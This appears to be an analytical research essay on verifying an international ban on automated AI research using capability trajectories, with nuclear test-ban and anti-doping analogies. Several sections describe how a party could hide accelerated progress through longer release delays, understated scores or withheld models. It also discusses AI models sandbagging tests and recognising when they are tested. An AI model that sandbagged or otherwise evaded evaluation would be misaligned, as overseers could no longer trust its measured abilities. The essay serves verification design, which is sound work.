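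Some of the other causes can also result from automated research, because AI systems can select data, design reinforcement learning tasks or find better uses for old ideas. In these cases, identifying the technical cause of a gain does not establish whether the party broke a ban on automated research.

| Cause | Trace it should leave | Evidence that would separate it | Could it breach an agreement? |
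|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared compute | Loss and index improve together, as after an ordinary larger run | Chip purchases, power use, inspections; model size and token count that do not fit the declared hours | Yes: reporting rules and any compute limit |
| Distillation | Quick gains in the copied skills, which slow near the teacher's level | The teacher's access logs; the student's training data | Yes, if the agreement bans copying; it may also break the teacher's terms of use |
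| Published methods | Several parties improve soon after publication | Publication dates; matching features in the model's design | Usually not, though a full halt might forbid using them |
| Stolen methods | One party jumps towards the efficiency of the method's owner | Intrusion records, staff movements, copied code | Yes, if the agreement covers theft; it is usually a crime in any case |
| New data | Largest gains in the subjects that the data cover | Old methods retrained on the new data; purchase records | Only if the rules restrict the data, or AI did prohibited work on it |
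| Delayed breakthrough | A slow stretch, a burst, then a return to the earlier rate | Dated notes and code; compute used in each run | Not under a ban on automation, if people did the research; a full halt might forbid using it |
| Reinforcement learning | Index rises while the base model's loss stays flat; gains fade as its share of compute fills up | Compute for each training stage; tests of base models | Not in itself under a ban on automation; it may exceed a limit on total training compute |
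| Automated research | Gains in several stages of training that persist and grow as models improve | Logs of what AI systems did; records of who chose and ran the experiments | Yes |

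## Withheld models and understated releases

A capability gain provides evidence only if someone can test the models that show it. A public capability trajectory records the models a party has released, their release dates and their test results. The party's true trajectory may be higher at every point, because developers hold most models back for weeks or months, offer some only to selected customers and never release others, and a model can score below its true ability in tests. The reasons are usually ordinary, so withholding a model is weak evidence that a party has something to hide.

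### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. One outsider guessed at the time, with little confidence, that internal models were usually about six months ahead of public ones. The lead may also be limited to certain skills, since a model that excels at competition mathematics is not necessarily the one a company's engineers want to use.

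On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that early-access customers were already testing the model. It announced the model 12 days later but limited its release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

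Outsiders could read these scores, but most could not run their own tests. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had published no official index score for Mythos, and that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend. But Anthropic's internal index put it 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6, or about five months ahead.

A smaller estimate comes from METR's graph of Anthropic's index, which includes unreleased models. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. The gaps within the pairs are 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, or nearly six weeks at the old pace of about 15. The estimate is rough because the scores have wide error bars. It probably understates the full gap because it compares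 closely related models, and a company may also be developing a larger model with no public counterpart.

These figures range from three weeks to seven months and measure different things, so a verifying body could not use any of them as a standard correction for what a party has not released.

### A single jump or a lasting change

With public models alone, Anthropic's record for 2026 was ambiguous. Mowshowitz accepts that one could have made a case for a single step up at Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. The return to the old trend with Opus 4.7 supported that reading. METR added unreleased models and, as Brinsa explains, dated them by when most Anthropic staff could use them. A jump alone no longer fitted the data. The estimated acceleration also rose, from the factor of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for a Haiku model to about 1.9. (A system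 card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

The newest models are so informative because the two explanations take time to diverge. Suppose a company's index score had been rising by 15 points a year. In one case, its pace doubles in October 2025. In the other, its pace never changes, but a larger model adds 7.5 points in April 2026. By April, the company has gained 15 points since October 2025 in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart. The scores then differ by 3.75 points in July and 7.5 points in October. In October, an outsider who sees every model three months late can see only the July difference, which is less than twice the 2-point error assumed earlier for a single score.

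Anthropic's break is visible in the ordinary public index, as nostalgebraist found. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, therefore goes too far when he argues that the acceleration is visible only when one counts internal models. The unreleased models do add evidence that the faster pace lasted.

dprkay doubts that they establish when the pace doubled. Concerned that METR's trend lines steer the reader towards one interpretation, dprkay redrew the graph in several ways, including without any lines, with public models only and with only the largest model family at each date. One version gave the jump and the 1.63-fold slope described earlier. In another, dprkay assumed that a new model takes ten weeks to affect research, because staff have to learn to use it and the next model has to be trained. The later slope was then 1.69 times the old one.

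dprkay agrees with METR that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast as before, but suspects that the doubling is recent and that the factor was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. It is hard to tell from the available scores. If the old pace was 15 points a year, six months at double that pace would add only 2.8 points more than six months at 1.63 times it.

Knowing each model's training compute would help more. dprkay points out that METR's finding about training compute might refer only to the change in slope, which would not rule out a jump. Mythos Preview could have followed the trend in training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it. Mythos would then look exceptional partly because the public models near it used unusually little compute. A verifying body with the compute figures for each model could check this directly.

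### How a growing delay hides a faster pace

Let C(t) be the capability of a party's best internal model at time t, and let L be the release delay. The best public model is then as capable as the best internal model was L earlier:

public capability at time t = C(t − L)

If internal capability rises at a steady pace, it follows that:

public slope = internal slope × (1 − rate at which L grows)

If the delay L is constant, the public trajectory runs late but has the same slope as the internal one. If L grows by three months in a year, its growth rate is 0.25 and public models improve at three-quarters of the internal pace.

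If a party doubles its internal pace, the public slope stays the same only if the delay grows by six months each year, because 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. In general, to hide a pace m times the old one, the delay has to grow by 1 − 1/m years each year. The labour column in the table uses the square-root formula and assumes that algorithms account for half of all progress and that experiment compute stays fixed.

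| Internal pace, compared with before | Labour speed-up needed | Growth in delay that keeps the public slope unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2× | 2 months a year |
| 1.5× | 4× | 4 months a year |
| 2× | 9× | 6 months a year |
| 3× | 25× | 8 months a year |
| 5× | 81× | 9.6 months a year |

A short extra delay in releases can hide a modest violation. A party that secretly doubled its research labour would look normal if its releases slipped by two months a year. A longer round of safety testing could cause that delay, even if the party didn't intend it to hide anything.

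Large violations are harder to sustain this way. Suppose a party that normally gains 15 points a year and releases models after three months doubles its pace. For the first three months it is still releasing models from before the change, so the public slope stays the same without any extra delay. To keep the slope the same after that, the party has to lengthen the delay to 7.5 months by one year after the change and 13.5 months by two years. Its internal lead over its own public models grows from under 4 points to about 19 after one year and 34 after two, and 34 points is more than two years of normal progress. If it then released its best model, the jump would trigger almost any alarm.

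Under the same equation, a compliant party can look guilty if release delays shorten. If competition pushes a company to cut its delay from nine months to three over a year, L shrinks by half a month per month and the public slope is 1.5 times the internal one. That is enough to reach the more sensitive alarm threshold considered earlier, even though the company's research has not sped up.

METR dated models by when staff could first use them, which removes the delay before release from the calculation. But the party has to disclose the models and supply those dates. Scher thinks evaluations could work if a verifying body had access to models before deployment, but not if development is entirely secret.

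### What a low score can establish

Even when evaluators have the right model, their tests give only a lower limit on its ability, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with better instructions, other tools or more time. Scher, citing earlier work by Barnett and Thiergart, states that evaluators cannot currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. High scores are therefore much better evidence that capabilities have improved than low scores are that they haven't.

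Some understatement involves no deception. Wildeford estimates very loosely that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Whatever the true ratio, a company that lets a model work for days on a hard problem will see abilities that an outside tester with a small budget will miss.

Sandbagging is the deliberate understatement of a model's capabilities, by its developer or by the model itself. Concern about models doing it has grown because they increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. In warning about such models, Scher cites Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview and a report from Meta's AI laboratory. A model that recognises a test may try harder rather than underperform,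 but either way evaluators can be less sure that its results reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a suspect model further on a correct example of the task consistently brought out its full ability. However, this sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

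That ambiguity matters less to a verifying body than to someone investigating the model's motives. The body needs to know what the model can do, and extra training that raises the score gives it a better estimate either way. The obstacle is access, because further training normally requires the model's weights or the developer's help. The body would also have to treat every model in the series alike, because training only the newest one would make the party appear to have accelerated.

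As with release delay, a constant error is less harmful than a growing one. If all of a party's models score 5 points too low, its trajectory still has the right slope. To hide a doubled pace by understating scores, a party that normally gains 15 points a year would have to increase the understatement by 15 points every year. Customers would probably start to notice that a released model was much better than its official scores, but an internal model has no customers who could notice this.

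### What the absence of an alarm shows

In the earlier Bayesian example, the alarm goes off for 60% of violators and 10% of compliant parties, so a year without an alarm lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 5% to about 2%. If withheld models and understated scores cut the alarm rate among violators to 20%, a year without an alarm would lower the estimate only to about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 parties, 40 of the 50 violators and 855 of the 950 compliant parties would set off no alarm, so violators would make up 40 of the 895 parties without one.

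| Share of violators that set off the alarm | Chance of violation after no alarm | Chance of violation after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 40% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

Concealment also makes each alarm weaker evidence of a violation, because a larger share of alarms then comes from compliant parties. Once violators trigger alarms only as often as compliant parties do, neither an alarm nor its absence helps distinguish the two.

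The second row could describe a world in which half of all violators conceal their progress and have a 20% alarm rate. The first row may be realistic if the verifying body can test every model in internal use. If it sees only releases, it should assume something closer to the third row, particularly for a party that knows how the monitoring works.

Additional years without an alarm add reassurance slowly. At a 20% alarm rate, it would take about seven quiet years to provide as much reassurance as one quiet year at 60%, assuming each year is an independent test. A party that hides its models successfully one year will probably manage it the next year too, so the real reassurance is smaller. A government that initially put the chance of a violation at 50% would still put it at 47% after one quiet year, compared with 31% without concealment.

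### Whether use gives hidden capability away

One reply is that a capability is valuable only if someone uses it, so a hidden lead must eventually show up in products, prices or military operations. Evaluators already reason somewhat like this. Although METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key domain. This was reasonable because the model had been released, and any of its many users might have noticed. The lack of reports would have been much weaker evidence if only Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model.

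Commercial pressure discourages companies from concealing a model for long. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index. If a company withholds a model for much longer than that, competitors may give away one that is as good. This pressure would weaken under an agreement that slowed all the competitors down, and it may not apply to a government project that does not depend on sales.

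Compute prices are a less direct signal. Todd suggests they might rise if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips, since better algorithms make each chip more valuable. But ordinary demand for AI also raises these prices, and it is impossible to tell from a market price which party has made a discovery.

Military use of a capability can stay hidden for decades. Britain read many of Germany's Enigma messages during the Second World War and acted on what it learned, but the public found out only in the 1970s. A state with a much better AI model for intelligence work would have similar reasons to keep it secret.

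The more basic answer to this argument is that a party can benefit from a model it uses only internally. In automated AI research, the main use of a good model is to help make the next one. Cotra notes that the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported refers to the use of internal models. Under an agreement, that use would itself be the violation, and the party could gain from it without releasing a product or conducting a military operation.

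The benefit of using models internally is less certain than those reports suggest. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Redwood Research described the evidence on how much Mythos had accelerated AI research as extremely limited. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's models could complete research tasks of only about 12 minutes with 80% reliability, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks gave nearly 27 hours. A company can still gain a lot by running enormous numbers of short tasks, but these figures make it less likely that a hidden model would make rapid research progress without human help.

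The argument from use is therefore strongest against a company that needs revenue and has competitors close behind. It offers little protection against a well-funded state project, which can use its models for research for years before anyone outside has a product to test.

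## From an anomaly to an inspection or an accusation

Someone has to decide how to respond to an unexplained gain, even if the decision is to do nothing. Scher argues that measured performance "cannot provide definitive evidence, only indicate a need for further investigation", because capability is hard to predict from inputs and models increasingly notice tests. The difficulty of prediction mainly weakens the case against a party whose models score high, while test awareness mainly makes low scores less reassuring.

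Governments and sports authorities have faced similar problems. In the 1980s, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of nuclear tests above an agreed limit, based on a faulty baseline. Anti-doping authorities look for suspicious changes in athletes' blood, but go through several more steps before charging anyone.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they had complied since 1976. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from P waves, the fast seismic waves that arrive first at distant stations. They averaged measurements from many stations into a magnitude, then converted it to a yield using a formula fitted to explosions of known size.

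Most of those explosions were in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so a Soviet test produced a larger magnitude than an American test of the same yield. American scientists had early warning of this problem from a 1965 test in Alaska, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

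Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

To correct for the rock, an analyst subtracts a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude first. The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 had magnitudes of up to about 6.2, and their estimated yield depends heavily on the correction:

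| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official American figure from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's figure for Kazakhstan) | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh complain that the government chose 0.2, despite evidence for at least 0.40, and never explained why. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. This precaution is sensible for a military planner, but it made lawful tests near the limit look like violations. Between 1981 and 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

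Critics of the treaty thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that tests once estimated at around 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. It also treated the concentration of most apparent violations at one site, Shagan River in Kazakhstan, as suspicious, but a calibration error for that site would produce the same pattern. A verifying body that revises an AI baseline in a party's favour should expect similar objections, even if its reasons are sound.

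Random error added to the confusion. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would therefore appear to exceed it. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit as Soviet tests did.

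In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine point out that he was almost equating uncertainty with evidence of guilt. A verifying body would make the same mistake if it called a party a probable violator merely because nobody could otherwise explain why its models had improved.

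### How calibration changed the picture

Combining independent measurements reduces random error. Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give a combined estimate accurate to a factor of 1.5. But if all three use a formula for the wrong kind of rock, the combined estimate is more precise but still contains the error from that formula. Similarly, extra benchmarks reduce the random error in a party's measured rate of progress but don't correct a baseline that is too low.

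To correct the formula, the United States needed data on Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Their opposition helped block the exchange that could have resolved their doubts, and it took place only in 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

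That year each government also let the other measure one of its explosions on site. The Reagan administration's preferred method, CORRTEX, records how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the device. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The State Department nevertheless declared the test compliant, and distant Soviet seismometers put it at 140 kilotons. By the standard Washington had applied to Soviet tests, Moscow could have alleged a likely violation.

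On-site measurements of the Soviet explosion reportedly gave 115 and 122 kilotons, in line with seismic estimates that had properly accounted for the rock. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, re-estimated the earlier tests by combining P waves with a second type of seismic wave. Sykes's formula converts the table's magnitude of 6.2 to about 152 kilotons. Five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimated yields above the limit, from 157 to 170 kilotons. Sykes judged all of them consistent with compliance, as the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, had done in 1988. But seismic methods could not have confidently detected an excess of 10% or less, though a Soviet test of 193 kilotons in 1973, before the limit applied, stood out clearly.

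The American government softened its charge in 1990, writing only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with the treaty's ratification that December.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban had exploited the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a ban, so this reading of the officials' motives is not neutral. Their technical argument is stronger, because Sykes, in research for the US Air Force, reached similar conclusions about the yields.

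In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a Canadian professor who writes about AI and strategy, describes a 1963 dispute over how to verify a complete nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology, so better measurements would not have settled the dispute. Daley expects any limit on AI to depend on the same kind of judgement.

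### The Athlete Biological Passport

The World Anti-Doping Agency adopted the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 because drug tests often miss blood doping. Athletes can increase their oxygen-carrying red blood cells with transfusions or the hormone EPO, and traces of either may soon disappear. The passport instead records an athlete's blood values over several years. No blood value is illegal in itself, so experts have to infer a prohibited act from an unusual result. A body verifying a ban on automated AI research would have to make the same kind of inference.

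A Bayesian model calculates the range in which each athlete's next value should fall. Before the first sample, it relies on what is normal among comparable athletes. Each new sample moves the range towards the athlete's own average and narrows it. In simplified form:

99% range = estimated average ± 2.58 × √(uncertainty in the average² + normal variation²)

Suppose, with invented figures, that men in a sport average 148 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood. Their individual averages differ with a standard deviation of 7, and each man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. The expected range for a newcomer is 126 to 170. After a man has given five readings that average 150, his expected range is about 136 to 164. A reading of 167 would be normal for a newcomer but would raise a flag for this man.

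The passport's rules set the specificity for a single value at 99%, so a clean athlete has about a 1% chance of a flag on each sample. The specificity for an unusual sequence of values is 99.9%. A clean athlete who gives ten independent samples has nearly a 10% chance of at least one flag from a single value, so a flag does not lead directly to a charge. An expert first reviews the profile without knowing whose it is. If the expert suspects doping, two others join the review, and all three must agree that doping is the likely explanation and that other causes are unlikely. They consider illness, altitude training, dehydration and mishandled samples. The athlete can then offer an explanation, which the experts assess before anyone brings a charge.

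This caution lets some doping through. In a 2011 experiment led by the anti-doping researcher Michael Ashenden, ten volunteers took small, frequent doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The total haemoglobin in their bodies rose by about 10%, but the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking EPO.

Wrongful findings are harder to count, because nobody knows for certain which of the accused were clean. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein received a two-year ban in 2009 for abnormal blood values, without a positive drug test. Her case predated the passport's formal rules. Haematologists later diagnosed an inherited blood disorder, and experts consulted by Germany's Olympic confederation concluded in 2015 that the values had not proved doping. Experts reviewing an anomaly can rule out only the causes they think of, so an AI developer could be wrongly accused if the real cause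 was a lawful discovery unfamiliar to them.

### Where the comparisons fail

An explosion of a given size at a given place sends out much the same seismic waves in any year, so Sykes could apply a new formula to tests from the 1970s. A healthy adult's haemoglobin also varies around a fairly steady level. But a compliant AI developer's capability is expected to rise, and the rate can change for lawful reasons, as it did in 2024. A baseline that is accurate this year may be wrong next year because somebody has published a better method.

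There is also much less data on AI models than on nuclear tests or athletes. The Soviet Union conducted about 278 underground nuclear explosions in the 14 years before ratification, and the passport's model draws on many athletes. A leading AI developer releases a handful of comparable models a year, and there are few leading developers to compare.

The treaty also limited yield itself, so a reliable measurement of 300 kilotons would have proved a violation without any investigation of how the Soviet Union had built the device. A limit on what a model can do would work the same way. But a ban on automated research restricts conduct, so even a perfect measurement of capability would not show whether prohibited research had produced it.

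Parties to an AI agreement could still borrow the idea of a joint experiment by training a reference model together, with agreed methods, data and compute, and testing it on the verifying body's benchmarks. This would help convert scores into effective compute, a step that is one of the largest sources of error in the baseline. It would not show how fast human researchers could be expected to find better methods, and the parties would have to repeat it as methods changed.

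### A graded response

Nobody can predict exactly how large a nuclear explosion will be, so the two governments in the test-ban treaty agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them, according to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. An AI agreement could go further and specify in advance what each level of evidence allows the verifying body to do.

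The process would begin with a confidential flag. Anterola and colleagues divide detecting an acceleration into measuring progress, setting a baseline trend and testing whether a new model departs from it. The parties would have to agree on all of this beforehand, including the numerical trigger, or they would argue about the method after seeing the result. Reviewers could also assess the trajectory without being told whose it is, as experts do with athletes' biological passports, though with so few developers they would often guess.

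The verifying body would then ask for an explanation. The party could point to any of the rival causes set out earlier, such as new data or a delayed breakthrough, but would have to offer evidence that others could check. It could also submit signed statements. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions attest that no prohibited research is under way, with penalties for lying like those American law imposes on executives who certify false accounts. Such statements require few resources, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

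If the explanation failed, the party would disclose its training records, including code changes, experiment logs and the compute used for each run. A cryptographically signed ledger would make it hard to rewrite these records after an anomaly was flagged. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read the code and report only findings that bear on compliance. Scher notes that inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had seen the right code and that nobody had manipulated it.

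Next, the verifying body would test unreleased models. It would need the date staff first used each one, because a party could otherwise present an old model as its latest. These tests would show whether the gain had continued and whether the party was holding back something much stronger.

An inspection would come last and would include site visits, interviews and a review of logs of what the party's AI systems had done. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, possibly because the request would itself look like an accusation, which would make the milder steps more valuable. For AI, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

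The earlier example of 50 violators and 950 compliant parties shows what the intermediate steps can achieve. Suppose, using invented rates, that 70% of flagged violators and 20% of flagged compliant parties fail to give an adequate explanation, and that records then contradict the declarations of 60% of those violators and 5% of those compliant parties.

| Stage | Violators left | Compliant parties left | Chance that a remaining party is a violator |
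|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flag | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| No adequate explanation | 21 | 19 | 53% |
| Records contradict declarations | 13 | 1 | 93% |

An accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about three times in four. An accusation made at the last stage would rarely be wrong, but 37 of the 50 violators would have escaped by then. The verifying body should therefore not certify a party as compliant just because it has closed a case.

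A large capability gain and a failed explanation can be reason enough for an inspection, but an accusation of automated research should rest on evidence of conduct, such as logs of AI systems choosing and running prohibited experiments. A party's refusal of a step does not prove guilt, but the agreement could let the verifying body move directly to the next one. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as tighter inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

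The steps also need deadlines. Passport cases can take more than a year without much harm, but a violator in AI keeps gaining during the review. If the five steps took a month each, a party that had doubled its pace would gain another five months of extra progress. Daley warns that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a violation only after the party has trained and copied the model. When the gain is very large, the verifying body should be able to request records and test unreleased models at the same time.

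### What a party must declare beforehand

A party cannot disclose records that it never kept, and figures that it compiles after a flag are easy to adjust. Chan and colleagues describe 14 measures of research automation, five of which would be especially useful as routine declarations:

| Declaration | How it helps to explain a gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by use, from pretraining and experiments to internal AI agents and customer service | Separates bigger training runs from more research; a shift towards internal agents suggests automation | Companies define the categories differently |
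| Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Supplies the labour figure for the baseline | Headcount can stay high while AI takes over many tasks |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Tends to rise as AI replaces staff | Also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
| How researchers divide their time | Shows a move from doing experiments to directing and checking AI | Raises privacy concerns and misses work away from the screen |
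| Permission lists: what AI systems may do without human approval | Comes closest to the conduct that a ban would restrict | Written rules may differ from practice |

Some of these figures would be easy to obtain. Companies already keep accounts of their research spending, and they probably track compute closely to control costs. But Chan and colleagues rate the compute breakdown as highly sensitive, because it reveals a developer's resources and research productivity to its rivals. Many leading companies stopped publishing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

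A verifying body would also need declarations of each model's training compute and the date of its first internal use. These should cover several years before the agreement begins, to show each party's earlier pace. The parties should exchange them at the start, because the test-ban treaty made the exchange of calibration data wait for ratification, which took 14 years.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures. But a false declaration is easier for the verifying body to prove than an abnormal rate of AI progress. If a party reports that internal AI agents use 10% of its compute and its job logs show 40%, it has broken the reporting rules.

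A capability trajectory can also reveal changes that declarations miss. If AI systems already do most of a company's research and the remaining human work is the bottleneck, automating the last human task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the figures the company reports. The first visible sign might be a faster rise in its models' scores.

### Costs and benefits

A false accusation can damage the agreement it is meant to protect. Parties that expect to be falsely accused have less reason to volunteer data, and without that data later accusations are harder to resolve. Much also depends on who judges the evidence. Van der Vink and Paine note that the American institutions responsible for judging whether limits on nuclear tests could be verified also opposed further limits. For AI, Daley proposes a panel trusted by both sides that would keep its methods secret but publish its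 conclusions and their uncertainty.

Investigations also expose trade secrets. Even regularly reported totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley describes a loop in which fear of exposure leads a party to share less, the remaining uncertainty leads others to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show that this tension between secrecy and access exists even in a voluntary assessment. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept. It is not yet known whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

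Parties will also adapt to how they are measured. The test-ban treaty gave both governments almost two years before its limit took effect, and they used the time to test large warheads intensively. Afterwards, Soviet tests clustered around 138 kilotons, and American tests showed a similar peak just below the limit. The limit came to matter less as missiles became more accurate and designers learned to extrapolate from smaller explosions. AI developers could likewise do as much automated research as possible before a ban, keep their measured progress just below the threshold, and focus on abilities that capability tests don't measure. They could also delay releases, which would leave outsiders with older models to study.

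The first reason to use capability evidence anyway is that it requires little access. A verifying body can test a released model much as a customer would, without entering a laboratory or seeing any code. Testing can start before a treaty exists, and a suspicious government can do it alone, as the United States did when it monitored Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

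It also forces a party that wants to cheat without being flagged to limit its gains, understate them or keep its best models away from customers. Cheating is risky even when measurements are uncertain. With a factor-of-2 error, a 300-kiloton nuclear test had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. A state that repeatedly tested at 200 kilotons would have faced a growing risk of detection. Once calibration had removed the systematic error, the average of ten such tests would have been about 2.6 standard errors above the limit. A state testing at exactly 150 kilotons would produce an average that high only about once in 200 times.

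An AI developer can run public benchmarks on a model before release and see roughly what a monitor will find, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. It can then retrain the model, delay its release or lower its scores. A verifying body can remove much of this advantage by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly, while retaining enough old tests to compare new models with earlier ones.
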